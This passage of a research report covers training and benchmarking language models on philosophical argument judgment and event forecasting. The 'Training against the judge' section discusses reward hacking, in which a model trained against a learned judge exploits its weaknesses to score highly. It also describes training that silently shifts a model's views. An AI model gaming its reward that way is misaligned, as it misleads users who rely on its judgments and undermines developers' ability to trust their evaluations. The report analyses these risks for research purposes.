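Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the first premise describes a belief, which is why the critique fails, but still wrote that the premise "smuggles in" moral content. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Putting worked examples in the prompt prevented some of these failures but not all.

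The example also shows why fluent writing can mislead. The mistaken critique is clear and relevant, and it resembles a familiar objection to arguments of this kind. An AI adviser misled in this way might endorse a familiar-sounding objection to a safety plan even though it doesn't apply.

### Scoring a model's judgment

Comparing a model's scores directly with an expert's can favor a model that cannot tell strong critiques from weak ones. Most critiques in LMCA are weak, with an average overall score a little above 0.3, and a judge that gave every critique this average would have a lower squared error than all but a few leading models. Cooper and colleagues therefore also check whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order.

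The simple pairwise ranking error is the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order, with ties counting as half an error. The team mainly uses a weighted version, in which a mistake costs more when the expert saw a bigger difference. If the expert's ratings are r₁ for the better critique and r₂ for the worse one, then:

- the error is r₁ − r₂ if the model prefers the worse critique
- it is half of that if the model rates them equally
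- it is 0 if the model gets the order right.

The team averages the error over the pairs for each position, then over all positions. Cooper gave the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1, so a model that reverses their order gets an error of 1 for that pair. Reversing two critiques that she rated 0.45 and 0.43 would give an error of only 0.02. The measure misses inaccurate ratings that are in the right order, so a model that rated the Aunt Dahlia critiques 0.9 and 0.95 would have no error.

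| Model | Date of version | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 0.173 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | January 2024 | 0.152 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.103 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |

Random guessing gets about half of the comparisons wrong, so a judge that got every comparison wrong would score about twice as much, or 0.35. GPT-5's score of 0.080 therefore means it got about 23% wrong, after weighting. The models' scores have margins of error of about 0.02 either way, so the ranking is much more reliable for models whose scores are far apart than for those whose scores are close.

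### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined LMCA with two other tests in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and is scored differently there. Epoch AI describes this score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't fully agree with one another, the team expects even an ideal judge to score only about 85.

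ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) makes up 20% of the index. It tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, if one copy of a model gives a 30% chance that AI systems are conscious, another copy should not give a 40% chance that they are conscious and deserve legal rights. Models generated nearly 14,000 such checks, but the index uses only the 567 that the team itself reviewed and approved. Failing a check proves that something is wrong, but passing proves much less, since a model that answered 50% to both questions in the example would pass.

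DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) makes up the remaining 20%. It covers situations where an agent's choice reveals something about what others will do, for example because the agent faces an accurate predictor or a copy of itself. According to Epoch AI, the index uses 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, and random guessing scores 40%. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes one question in which Alice is about to play a game with transparent boxes against a demon that predicts her choices. The model must say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask.

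Another 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Decision theorists disagree about what to do when the other player is a copy, so these questions do not count towards the index.

The practical maximum is 85 on LMCA and about 100 on the other tests, so the ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1.

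Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Epoch AI's index of general capability shows a similar pattern, rising steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. The two scales are not comparable, but the similar trends weaken the worry that ordinary training leaves conceptual reasoning behind, at least as these tests measure it.

General ability doesn't fully explain the scores, though. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' other models on many external benchmarks, but not on this index. Cooper and colleagues mainly measure how well models judge arguments, and a model that can recognise a good objection may still be unable to think of one.

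The tests will not stay useful for long. Fable 5 already answers 98% of the scored DTBench questions correctly. The team loosely expects LMCA to start saturating in about August 2027, when the best models will score too close to the maximum to be told apart. The team is very unsure when ACCoRD will saturate.

### Does longer reasoning help?

In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found little sign that models judge arguments better when they think for longer. They compared ten pairs of models, with and without extended "thinking". The thinking version had a lower ranking error in six pairs, a higher one in three, and the same one in the last. Most differences were small compared with the margins of error. The team's best guess was that models learn to think at length mainly on mathematics and code, and that this does not carry over to philosophy. If longer thinking did improve judgment, users could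 get better judgment by using more inference compute, and special training data might not be needed.

But the prompt asked every model to reason step by step, so even the versions without extended thinking wrote out some reasoning first. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an experiment that the LMCA team published in August 2026, instead compared reasoning first with rating straight away. Reasoning reduced the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050, and that of Qwen 3.6-27B, a much weaker judge, only from 0.108 to 0.100.

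Some reasoning therefore seems to help, especially in a strong model. It is unclear whether very long reasoning adds much, because the newer experiment did not compare short reasoning with long, and the older one used outdated models.

### Training a judge

The small loss for Qwen mattered because the team wanted a judge that could rate a critique without writing anything out. The usual way to get a stable rating is to have a model reason about the same critique several times and average the results, which takes a lot of compute. Training a model to do this is also hard, because the experts mostly left scores without explanations, and writing out example reasoning for every critique would take them far longer than rating it.

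The team chose Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 27 billion parameters. The model reads a position and a critique and must answer with a digit from 0 to 9. Before it produces the digit, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The team takes the average:

rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

This takes one pass through the model and gives the same result every time.

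Training the model to match the expert's average alone would have a flaw. For a critique in the middle of the scale, the model could give half its probability to 0 and half to 9, as if the critique were either worthless or perfect. The team instead built a bell-shaped target around the expert's rating r, with most of the probability on nearby digits:

q(d) ∝ exp(−(d − r)² / 2σ²)

loss = −Σ q(d) ln p(d)

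Here d is a digit, q(d) is its target probability, and σ sets the width of the bell. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target. A near miss adds much less loss than a distant one, which suits uncertain ratings.

The team split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split, with three passes through the training data. All five judges had a lower error than the original model on critiques they had not seen. On average, training closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8, and the trained judges often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

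Training used little data. One training set had only 343 critiques, which an expert could rate once in roughly 30 to 90 hours if they were all short. This is the most encouraging result for anyone considering using curated data. It suggests that Qwen could already distinguish good critiques from bad ones better than its original ratings indicated, and that a little training was enough to improve those ratings.

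Most of the improvement came from recognising very bad critiques. One test set included 100 critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower, 58 by language models and 42 by humans. The original Qwen gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the AI-written critiques and 10% of the human ones. After training, it gave none of the 100 such a high score. A judge like this would be useful for filtering out weak AI-written arguments, but the experiment gives less reason to trust it to choose between two good ones.

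Three passes through the data turned out to be too few. The team trained for twelve passes on one of its five divisions of the data, using fewer critiques (262) so that it could set some aside for validation.

| Ranking error on that division | Original model | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer training roughly halved the original error in English. The result is close to the 0.050 that Opus 4.8 achieved in the team's earlier comparison, although that comparison used a different set of critiques. After twelve passes, the model reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly. It also did better on new examples, although such a close fit often means that a model has memorised its training examples and will do worse on new ones. This is promising, but the team has tested only one division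 and still needs to repeat the test on the other four.

At best, the experiment produced a cheaper judge. Opus 4.8 still did better in the main comparison, so the training did not yield a more accurate judge than was already available. The team also didn't test whether training made Qwen better at constructing arguments or answering philosophical questions.

### Whose judgment the model learns

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version of LMCA, so a model trained on it mostly learns to predict what one person thinks of an argument. If she has a blind spot, the model will learn it and will score higher on a test based on her ratings as a result.

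The team examined this with 52 critiques that four people rated independently. Two others rated some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, and were told to change a score only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. On a combined measure of all the scores, the raters' original ratings differed from the eventual average by 0.08 to 0.13, their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07, and GPT-5's ratings by 0.17. The comparison favors the humans somewhat, since their own ratings are part of the average, but it suggests that the scores reflect more than one person's taste.

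Some disagreements remained after the discussion. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. According to the critique, it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. A model trained on her ratings would learn the minority view. The disagreement depended on how compelling each rater found the example, so rating arguments still required intuition.

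Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, which limits what their agreement can show. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. In 2025 they said they would probably collect more second ratings. The number of additional ratings then rose from 507 to 679, but the number of critiques grew faster. Ratings from people in other philosophical traditions would provide a better test than more ratings from the same group.

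### Style and substance

A model could also do well on LMCA by learning the style of good critiques. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the team are almost always strong. The experts did not see the source of the critiques they rated, but they could often guess it. A model that simply marked down anything that sounded like a chatbot might score fairly well.

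To test whether training had only taught the judges to recognise particular phrases, the team reworded the critiques and also translated them into Mandarin. If it had, these changes should have removed most of the gain. The trained judges kept their advantage on the reworded versions. In Mandarin, two of the five did worse than the original model after three passes, though the twelve-pass judge did almost as well as in English.

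A paraphrase still keeps other clues, such as the critique's rough length and structure, the premise it names or the number of examples it gives. The team says the test doesn't prove that the judge is following the argument. A harder test would use pairs of critiques by the same author, similar in length and tone, where only one is sound. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques come fairly close, because they open in almost the same way and blame different premises.

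The team's selection of critiques may also exaggerate the gain. The team deliberately kept some bad critiques because AI judges had liked them. Correcting the original Qwen on these critiques is useful, but everyday arguments may mislead AI judges less often.

### Training against the judge

The team hopes to use its judge as a reward model that scores another model's critiques during reinforcement learning. A few hundred human judgments could then provide practically unlimited feedback on questions whose answers can't be checked.

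It would also put the judge under much greater pressure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. In AI training this often takes the form of reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing the task well. The team expects this to be a major challenge, because the judge probably has many weaknesses a model could exploit.

The test on junk critiques gives only limited reassurance. A judge could make no serious mistakes on 100 bad critiques and still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if a model wrote 100 bad critiques of a difficult position, the judge would have about a 95% chance of giving at least one of them a very high score. Reinforcement learning would then encourage the model to write more like that one. The errors that matter most may be too rare to show up in an ordinary test set.

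Epistemic misalignment is a particular danger here because someone who asks an AI adviser whether a moral argument succeeds may never find out that the adviser learned to rate arguments higher when they are written confidently.

Training can unintentionally change a model's philosophical views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training the model Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Causal decision theory recommends defecting here, because one's own choice does not cause the copy's choice. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is, so nobody can say whether the training moved Kimi towards the truth. But someone who asked Kimi about decision theory would have no way of knowing that the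 games had shaped its answer.

Tests such as LMCA and DTBench can help developers notice such changes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) included both in their checks for side effects after training models to avoid risky gambles. Testing with the data is safer than using it as a reward, because the model isn't trained to score well on it.

If the team trains a model against its judge, experts will have to keep rating the outputs that the judge scores highest and add the judge's mistakes to its training data. The team already does something similar when it collects critiques on which AI judges disagree. Each round takes more expert time, so the supply of feedback would still be limited.

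### How much time the ratings could buy

Closing half of the gap to Opus 4.8 reduced Qwen's ranking error by about 0.03. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the best models' error fell by about 0.004 a month, so the gain is worth about eight months of progress. But most of that fall had happened by October 2024, and at the slower rate since then, the gain is worth about a year. The margins of error are too wide to say which rate is right, and the judge experiment used a different selection of critiques. The index doesn't provide a better estimate, because it scores LMCA by correlation, which cannot be converted into ranking error.

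Those 8 to 12 months apply only to users who have to run a small model on their own machines, like the ministry with confidential papers.

The best models are expected to saturate LMCA, which limits how far this work could bring them forward. If ordinary progress will take them close to the ceiling in about a year, even a perfect judge today would be only about a year early by this measure. If similar training closed half of a leading model's remaining distance to the ceiling, and progress stayed steady, the gain would be about six months. The team has not shown that training can do this, and a leading model might benefit less than Qwen did, since so much of Qwen's improvement came from junk critiques. Zero to six months is a reasonable guess for judging arguments, before deductions for building time and rival work.

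Writing good arguments would be a more valuable skill, but there is no basis yet for a similar estimate. LMCA offers a way to measure this skill. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another rates the critique after seeing the existing critiques and their human scores. The team says these ratings are fairly accurate, so the method could be used to test whether training a model against the rater improves its arguments, with experts checking a sample.

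The amount of human work needed is also uncertain. A few hundred critiques were enough to improve a judge, but improving a reasoner could take as many ratings as Forethought expects, which is dozens of times the current number. Thirty times the current number of critiques would be about 44,000, and rating each once would take one person two to six years full-time at the pace for short texts. Several experts working in parallel could finish much sooner and would make the data less dependent on one person's judgment, but the team would first have to find and train them. LMCA may saturate in about a year, so recruiting more raters and collecting harder arguments are the parts of this work that would benefit most from starting now.

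## Targeted post-training: teaching models to forecast from events that have resolved

Each rating in LMCA takes an expert several minutes, and another expert may disagree with it. Forecasting is the easiest epistemic skill to train because, as *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "time creates free supervision". The result of next month's election, for example, will show how good a forecast of it was, so no expert has to rate the forecast.

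Developers can train a language model to forecast using events that happened after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. The outcomes of these events are already known but aren't in that text, so a developer can ask the model to forecast last month's events, check its answers straight away and train it on the results.

### From news article to training signal

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, automated the whole process. They started with 248,321 news articles that five outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025, and proceeded like this:

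1. A language model reads an article and writes up to three questions that someone could have asked before the event, each with some background, a deadline and the answer. One sample question asks who Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025.
2. A second model rejects questions that the article doesn't settle, keeps the best one from each article and removes hints about the answer.
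3. The model in training receives the question and up to five news passages, all published at least a month before the deadline.
4. It reasons its way to an answer and a probability, and does this eight times.
5. A small model checks each answer against the true one, and a program turns the result into a reward.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the reasoning behind the better-rewarded attempts more likely in future.

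Only 52,183 of the 744,963 candidate questions (7%) passed the filters. The second model rejected 60%, and more than 40% of those it selected still contained the answer word for word. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only the leaks.

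Prediction markets are the other main source of questions. On a market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. These questions have clear rules and confirmed outcomes, but people have to write them, and most have yes-or-no answers. A model that reasons badly still gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. Open questions, such as one asking for a prime minister's name, are much harder to get right by luck. But training on open questions alone did not improve the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the final training set.

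### Rewards that make honesty pay

The reward has to encourage the model to report the probability it actually arrives at. A scoring rule is called proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper, but some natural-looking rewards are not. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the distance between the forecast p and the outcome. If the event has a 70% chance, the expected reward is:

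0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest when p is 100%, so the model would learn to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

Turtel and colleagues used another proper scoring rule, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens would get a score of negative infinity, so they kept all forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

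A proper scoring rule can still give a model little incentive to guess on hard questions. For open-ended questions, Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score so that an answer given with confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability π of being right, the expected score is 2πq − q², which is highest at q = π, where it equals π². A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, therefore scores 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

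Adding one point for every right answer raised the expected reward in this example to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so a model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

### How GRPO can undo the scoring rule

Many developers train forecasters with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm from DeepSeek. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Standard GRPO then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division distorts the model's probabilities because the spread of the rewards depends on how the event turned out.

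Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model answers 70% half the time and 90% the other half. Both answers are ten points off, so training should favour neither. The table uses the negative Brier score as the reward.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answering 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.17 |
| Reward for answering 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.17 |
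| 90% answer compared with the group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | 0 |
| The same, divided by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Without the division, the occasional large loss exactly balances the frequent small gains. The division makes each gain the same size as each loss, so the more frequent gains outweigh the losses and the model moves towards 90%.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derived the probability that the distorted training aims for. When the groups are large, it replaces each outcome's true chance with

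true chance ÷ spread of the rewards when that outcome occurs

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here that gives 0.8 / 0.04 = 20 for the event and 0.2 / 0.16 = 1.25 against it, so the target is 20 / 21.25, or 94%. The target then keeps moving. If the model's answers come to be split between 90% and 98%, it rises to about 98%.

Bereket and Leskovec had already identified the problem for yes-or-no outcomes in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). They simulated 10,000 questions with known probabilities and trained a very simple model on them. With the division, the model learned to answer either 1% or 99%, the most extreme options available. Its calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, and the error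 was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

In both experiments, the two versions were about equally good at picking the likelier outcome, so a developer who only checked accuracy would miss the damage. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with real events. With a log-score reward, training with the division worsened their model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.779, while training without it improved the score to 0.687. Chandak, Turtel and their colleagues also leave the division out.

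Even with the right algorithm, a single outcome is a noisy training signal. If a die lands on six, a forecast of 100% gets a higher reward than the correct forecast of one in six, as Levy (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Levy therefore trained on current market prices for the 512 busiest questions on Polymarket. The forecasts of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

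However, closeness to the market was also the training goal, and a model that learns from prices can at best imitate the crowd. Levy argues that training on outcomes had given weaker results because outcomes are noisy. But the version of GRPO that Levy describes includes the division, which distorts training on uncertain outcomes much more than training on fixed prices. This flaw in the algorithm may therefore explain some of the weaker results that Levy attributes to noise. More recent studies have trained successfully on outcomes alone.

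### Gains when someone else finds the evidence

Turtel and colleagues at Lightning Rod Labs trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. Another model wrote the questions from news published before each forecast date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked up the outcomes. Lightning Rod Labs offers a platform for generating this kind of data. The researchers then tested the trained model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus.

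| Model | Brier score on Metaculus | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The trained model scored 27% better than the untrained one and also beat a model seven times its size. On 500 automatically written questions, the improvement was 19%.

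The untrained model, though, was barely better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Calibration error halved, which suggests that much of the gain came from correcting overconfidence. That is useful, but a model that is already well calibrated would gain less from the training.

Chandak and colleagues' model, OpenForecaster8B, has 8 billion parameters. They tested it on 302 open-ended questions about events between May and August 2025, drawn from five news outlets whose articles were not used in training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times as large, and named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, though several large models were more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B did clearly better than OpenForecaster8B on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training also improved OpenForecaster8B's calibration outside forecasting, on tests of general knowledge and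 science.

### Training the model to search

In both of these studies, the model forecasts from articles selected for it. If those articles leave out the decisive fact, better reasoning can't recover it. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a model that also finds its own evidence. Their system, AlphaBet, started from GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model from July 2025. It can search an archive of dated news, read articles and run calculations before it gives a probability for each possible outcome.

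They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events. It forecast each event on at least three dates, using only articles published by then, which produced 3,965 training tasks. The test, Forecast-Dojo, covered 230 later events, between March and May 2026. Its Brier score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, so the figures aren't comparable with those from Metaculus.

| Forecaster | Brier score on Forecast-Dojo | Picked the right outcome |
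|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 23% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 42% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47% |
| AlphaBet, trained on several dates | 0.626 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 50% |

On a second test, FutureX, AlphaBet improved from 0.612 to 0.528, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.497. AlphaBet was still well behind the market, typically assigning the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the market did, up from about half before training.

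Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap and a reporting gap. Suppose everything in the archive would justify a forecast of 80%, the articles the model found would justify 60%, and the model answers 50%. The information gap is the drop from 80% to 60%, and the reporting gap is the drop from 60% to 50%. They prove that, under a proper scoring rule and without leaks, the average losses from these gaps add up to the whole shortfall.

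To see which one had narrowed, they gave several readers the articles that each version of the model had found and made them forecast without searching.

| Reader | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by AlphaBet |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 |

AlphaBet's articles improved every reader's score by 0.011 to 0.016. Replacing the untrained reader with AlphaBet improved the score by about 0.06, so roughly four-fifths of the gain came from better use of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra used the articles better than AlphaBet did without any forecasting training from Ye and colleagues, so a strong general model may already have much of the skill this training develops.

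Training methods also don't transfer reliably between set-ups. When Ye and colleagues applied Chandak's method to GLM-4.5-Air, its score on FutureX improved, but its score on Forecast-Dojo worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 (lower is better). The trained model searched less than the original, perhaps because it was given articles during training and didn't have to find them. It also named only one answer, and converting that answer into a full set of probabilities may have worsened its score.

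Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for this kind of training in *Do Your Own Research*. They took a version of Qwen3.5 that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, let it search the web, and trained it on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools (lower is better). The smaller model cost about 1.1 cents per question, compared with about 24 cents for Opus 4.5.

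The lead is too small to be meaningful. Over 265 questions, a margin of 0.002 adds up to about 0.53 in squared error. One event turning out differently could have erased the lead if the two forecasts for it were 27 percentage points apart. Opus 4.5 was also nearly a year old, and stronger Claude models were already available.

Both scores are slightly worse than the coin toss's 0.25. The questions were hard because the set excluded those on which the market was already confident, but the market still scored 0.189. On the 104 most uncertain questions, the trained model's lead grew to 0.007, but its score of 0.274 was further behind the coin toss's.

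The test may also have favoured the model that had been trained with the search tool. Each model could make only three searches, and a strict filter removed anything that might reveal the outcome. In one published example, two of Opus 4.5's three searches returned nothing, and the filter blocked the only page it tried to read, a Wikipedia article. The trained model had learned to work within these limits. Before training it gave no forecast on 21% of questions, and afterwards it almost always gave one. Afifi and colleagues do show that a cheap model can learn to use a restricted search tool about as well as an expensive one that hasn't been trained with it.

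### Keeping the future out

These results all depend on hiding the outcome from the model. Questions can reveal it, as Chandak and colleagues found, and so can search results. An article dated 3 May might contain an update from 20 May, and a search engine might rank a page highly because of something that happened later. Chandak, Ye and their colleagues therefore used an archive of fixed news snapshots. Levy, like Afifi and colleagues, let models read Wikipedia pages as they stood on the forecast date.

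Removing the outcome from the model's own memory is harder. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a model whose training text includes both a company's loan announcement and later reports that its shares rose sharply. When the model is given the announcement and asked what the shares will do, it may recall the answer and appear to predict it. The paper's test leaves out the announcement and prompts the model for what it recalls, given only the company's name and the date. If the model can recall which way the shares moved, its forecast for that day deserves little trust.

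Using only events from after the model's release avoids this problem, but few such events are available for a new model. A model's stated knowledge cutoff is less reliable than its release date. Turtel and colleagues tested Qwen3 on forecasts dated from February 2025 onwards and wrote that all their training events came after its knowledge cutoff. But Qwen3 came out in April 2025, and Chandak and colleagues could find no official cutoff date for it. Qwen3's poor score before the forecasting training suggests it remembered few of the outcomes, though it doesn't rule out some leakage.

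The cleanest remedy is to train a model from scratch on text that ends at a known date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text). In a stock-market test, models that could draw on later information appeared to earn 26.4 basis points (about a quarter of a percentage point) more per standard deviation than the date-limited models, but an investor would not have earned that extra return in practice.

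He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, trained similar models to follow instructions. They treat the results as a conservative lower bound on how predictable events are, because the models' accuracy can't come from leaked outcomes.

The weakness of these models is that they are small. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the largest in the families with yearly cutoffs has 4 billion parameters, while GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion. Models with older cutoffs have further problems because their training text has to come from scanned pages. One trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". A forecasting method might fail on models this weak but work on a strong one, or vice versa.

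### From next week to the next decade

Most of the training covers the very near future. Half of AlphaBet's training tasks were due to resolve within eight days. Turtel and colleagues used periods of days to several weeks, and Afifi and colleagues used 7 to 90 days. But an AI company deciding whether to release a model needs forecasts for the next six months, and a government may need them for the next ten years.

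Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to slightly longer periods. Training AlphaBet on several dates per event instead of one improved its score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the deadline and by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead. OpenForecaster8B's results got worse with each month from May to August 2025, but it outperformed the untrained model in every month.

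For questions that run until 2028, Chandak and colleagues could only check whether the forecasts were consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to 100%. They report improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency in the main text, but the detailed results in the appendix show 15% and 4%. After training, the model did worse on the check that the probabilities of "will" and "won't" add up to 100%. As with ACCoRD, even perfect consistency would be little evidence of accuracy.

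There are also reasons to expect the skill to fade for distant or unprecedented events. A forecast for next week can rely on current news and on most things staying as they are, but both help much less over ten years. Unprecedented events have no record of similar cases to learn from, and the Brier score barely penalizes errors in estimating small risks. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and the model forecasts 0.1%, its expected score worsens by only 0.00008. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 70% worsens it by 0.01, over a hundred times as much. Under the log score, the penalties are about 0.014 and 0.022, so the log score is much better suited to training for rare dangers.

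The log score also has a flaw if developers set a minimum probability for it. Ye and colleagues showed that if a program treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, a model does best by reporting zero for every smaller risk.

Forecasts that compare options are also hard to train on. The managers deciding whether to release a model wanted one forecast for releasing it now and another for waiting eight weeks. They can only do one of these, so the forecast for the other can't be scored. Companies that wait probably also differ from those that don't, so it's risky to infer the results of one choice from cases where people made the other.

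Models with historical cutoffs let researchers test long-range forecasting without waiting. A researcher can ask a model whose knowledge ends in 2013 about 2023 and check the answer today. Forethought suggests that such models might be the most useful near-term investment in AI forecasting. But there is only one history to test them on. Thousands of questions about 2020 would depend partly on the same pandemic, so they would provide far less evidence than thousands of independent questions. Training a model to forecast ten years ahead would remain much harder than training it to forecast ten days ahead, even if the model were very large.

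### What the training buys

The training itself is cheap. Chandak and colleagues spent about $3,000 creating their training and test questions. Their final run took about 1,000 hours on H100 chips, or 20,000 hours including all their experiments. AlphaBet's final run took about 62 hours on 136 of the newer H200 chips, or roughly 8,400 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, Chandak and colleagues' final run cost about $3,000 and AlphaBet's about $25,000.

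The time saved depends on who is using the forecaster. On one of its two tests, AlphaBet raised a model from July 2025 to the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out about seven months later, in February 2026. People who could use Sonnet 4.6 still gained no time, because AlphaBet trained on events up to the end of that month and couldn't have been ready before Sonnet 4.6 was. An organisation that has to run an open model on its own machines may have gained some, since on Forecast-Dojo AlphaBet also beat several larger open models from early 2026. One of those models, Kimi K2.5, was still better on FutureX.

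Part of AlphaBet's gain did not require training. Software that guided the unchanged model through its research and averaged four forecasts had already reduced the model's score from 0.731 to 0.671.

Dividing Turtel and colleagues' 0.068 improvement in Brier score by the ForecastBench trend gives an absurd result, about two to four years of progress, because the trend describes the best models and Qwen3-32B started out close to a coin toss. If similar training improved a leading model's score by 0.01, about a seventh as much, the gain would equal three to seven and a half months of progress, as in the earlier ForecastBench example. Even this smaller estimate is a guess, because none of these studies trained a leading model.

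An AI company could get this gain with little delay, because months usually pass between the end of a model's training text and its release. Ye and colleagues list Sonnet 4.6's knowledge as reliable up to May 2025, nine months before its release. Chandak's pipeline produced about 3,300 usable questions for each month of news, so two months would supply more than Turtel and colleagues used. The company would have to make sure that the training data contained no later text. Outsiders can't start until the model is released and may not finish before the next one is out.

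Companies also have good reasons to do this without encouragement. Forethought thinks there is probably already enough appetite to invest in forecasting, and Amazon and Lightning Rod Labs have both supported this research. So a reasonable guess is that targeted post-training would bring forward short-range forecasting by the best models by zero to six months, with outside projects near the lower end.

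Outside funding could make more difference to long-range forecasting than to short-range forecasting. Customers can judge a short-range forecaster within weeks, but they would wait years to judge a long-range one, so companies have less reason to build it. A large model with a strict historical cutoff would let researchers start measuring long-range forecasting skill now. It would cost far more than the training runs described here, because someone would have to pre-train it from scratch.

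## Scaffolding: forecasting systems built around existing models

A scaffold can improve a model's forecasts without any training. Anyone who can pay to use a model can build a scaffold for it, so outsiders can start on the day the model comes out.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe an unusually well-documented example, which they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater around OpenAI's o3. It answers yes-or-no questions in four steps:

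1. Ten copies of the model research the question separately. Each one chooses its own searches, reads the results, searches again if necessary and gives a probability.
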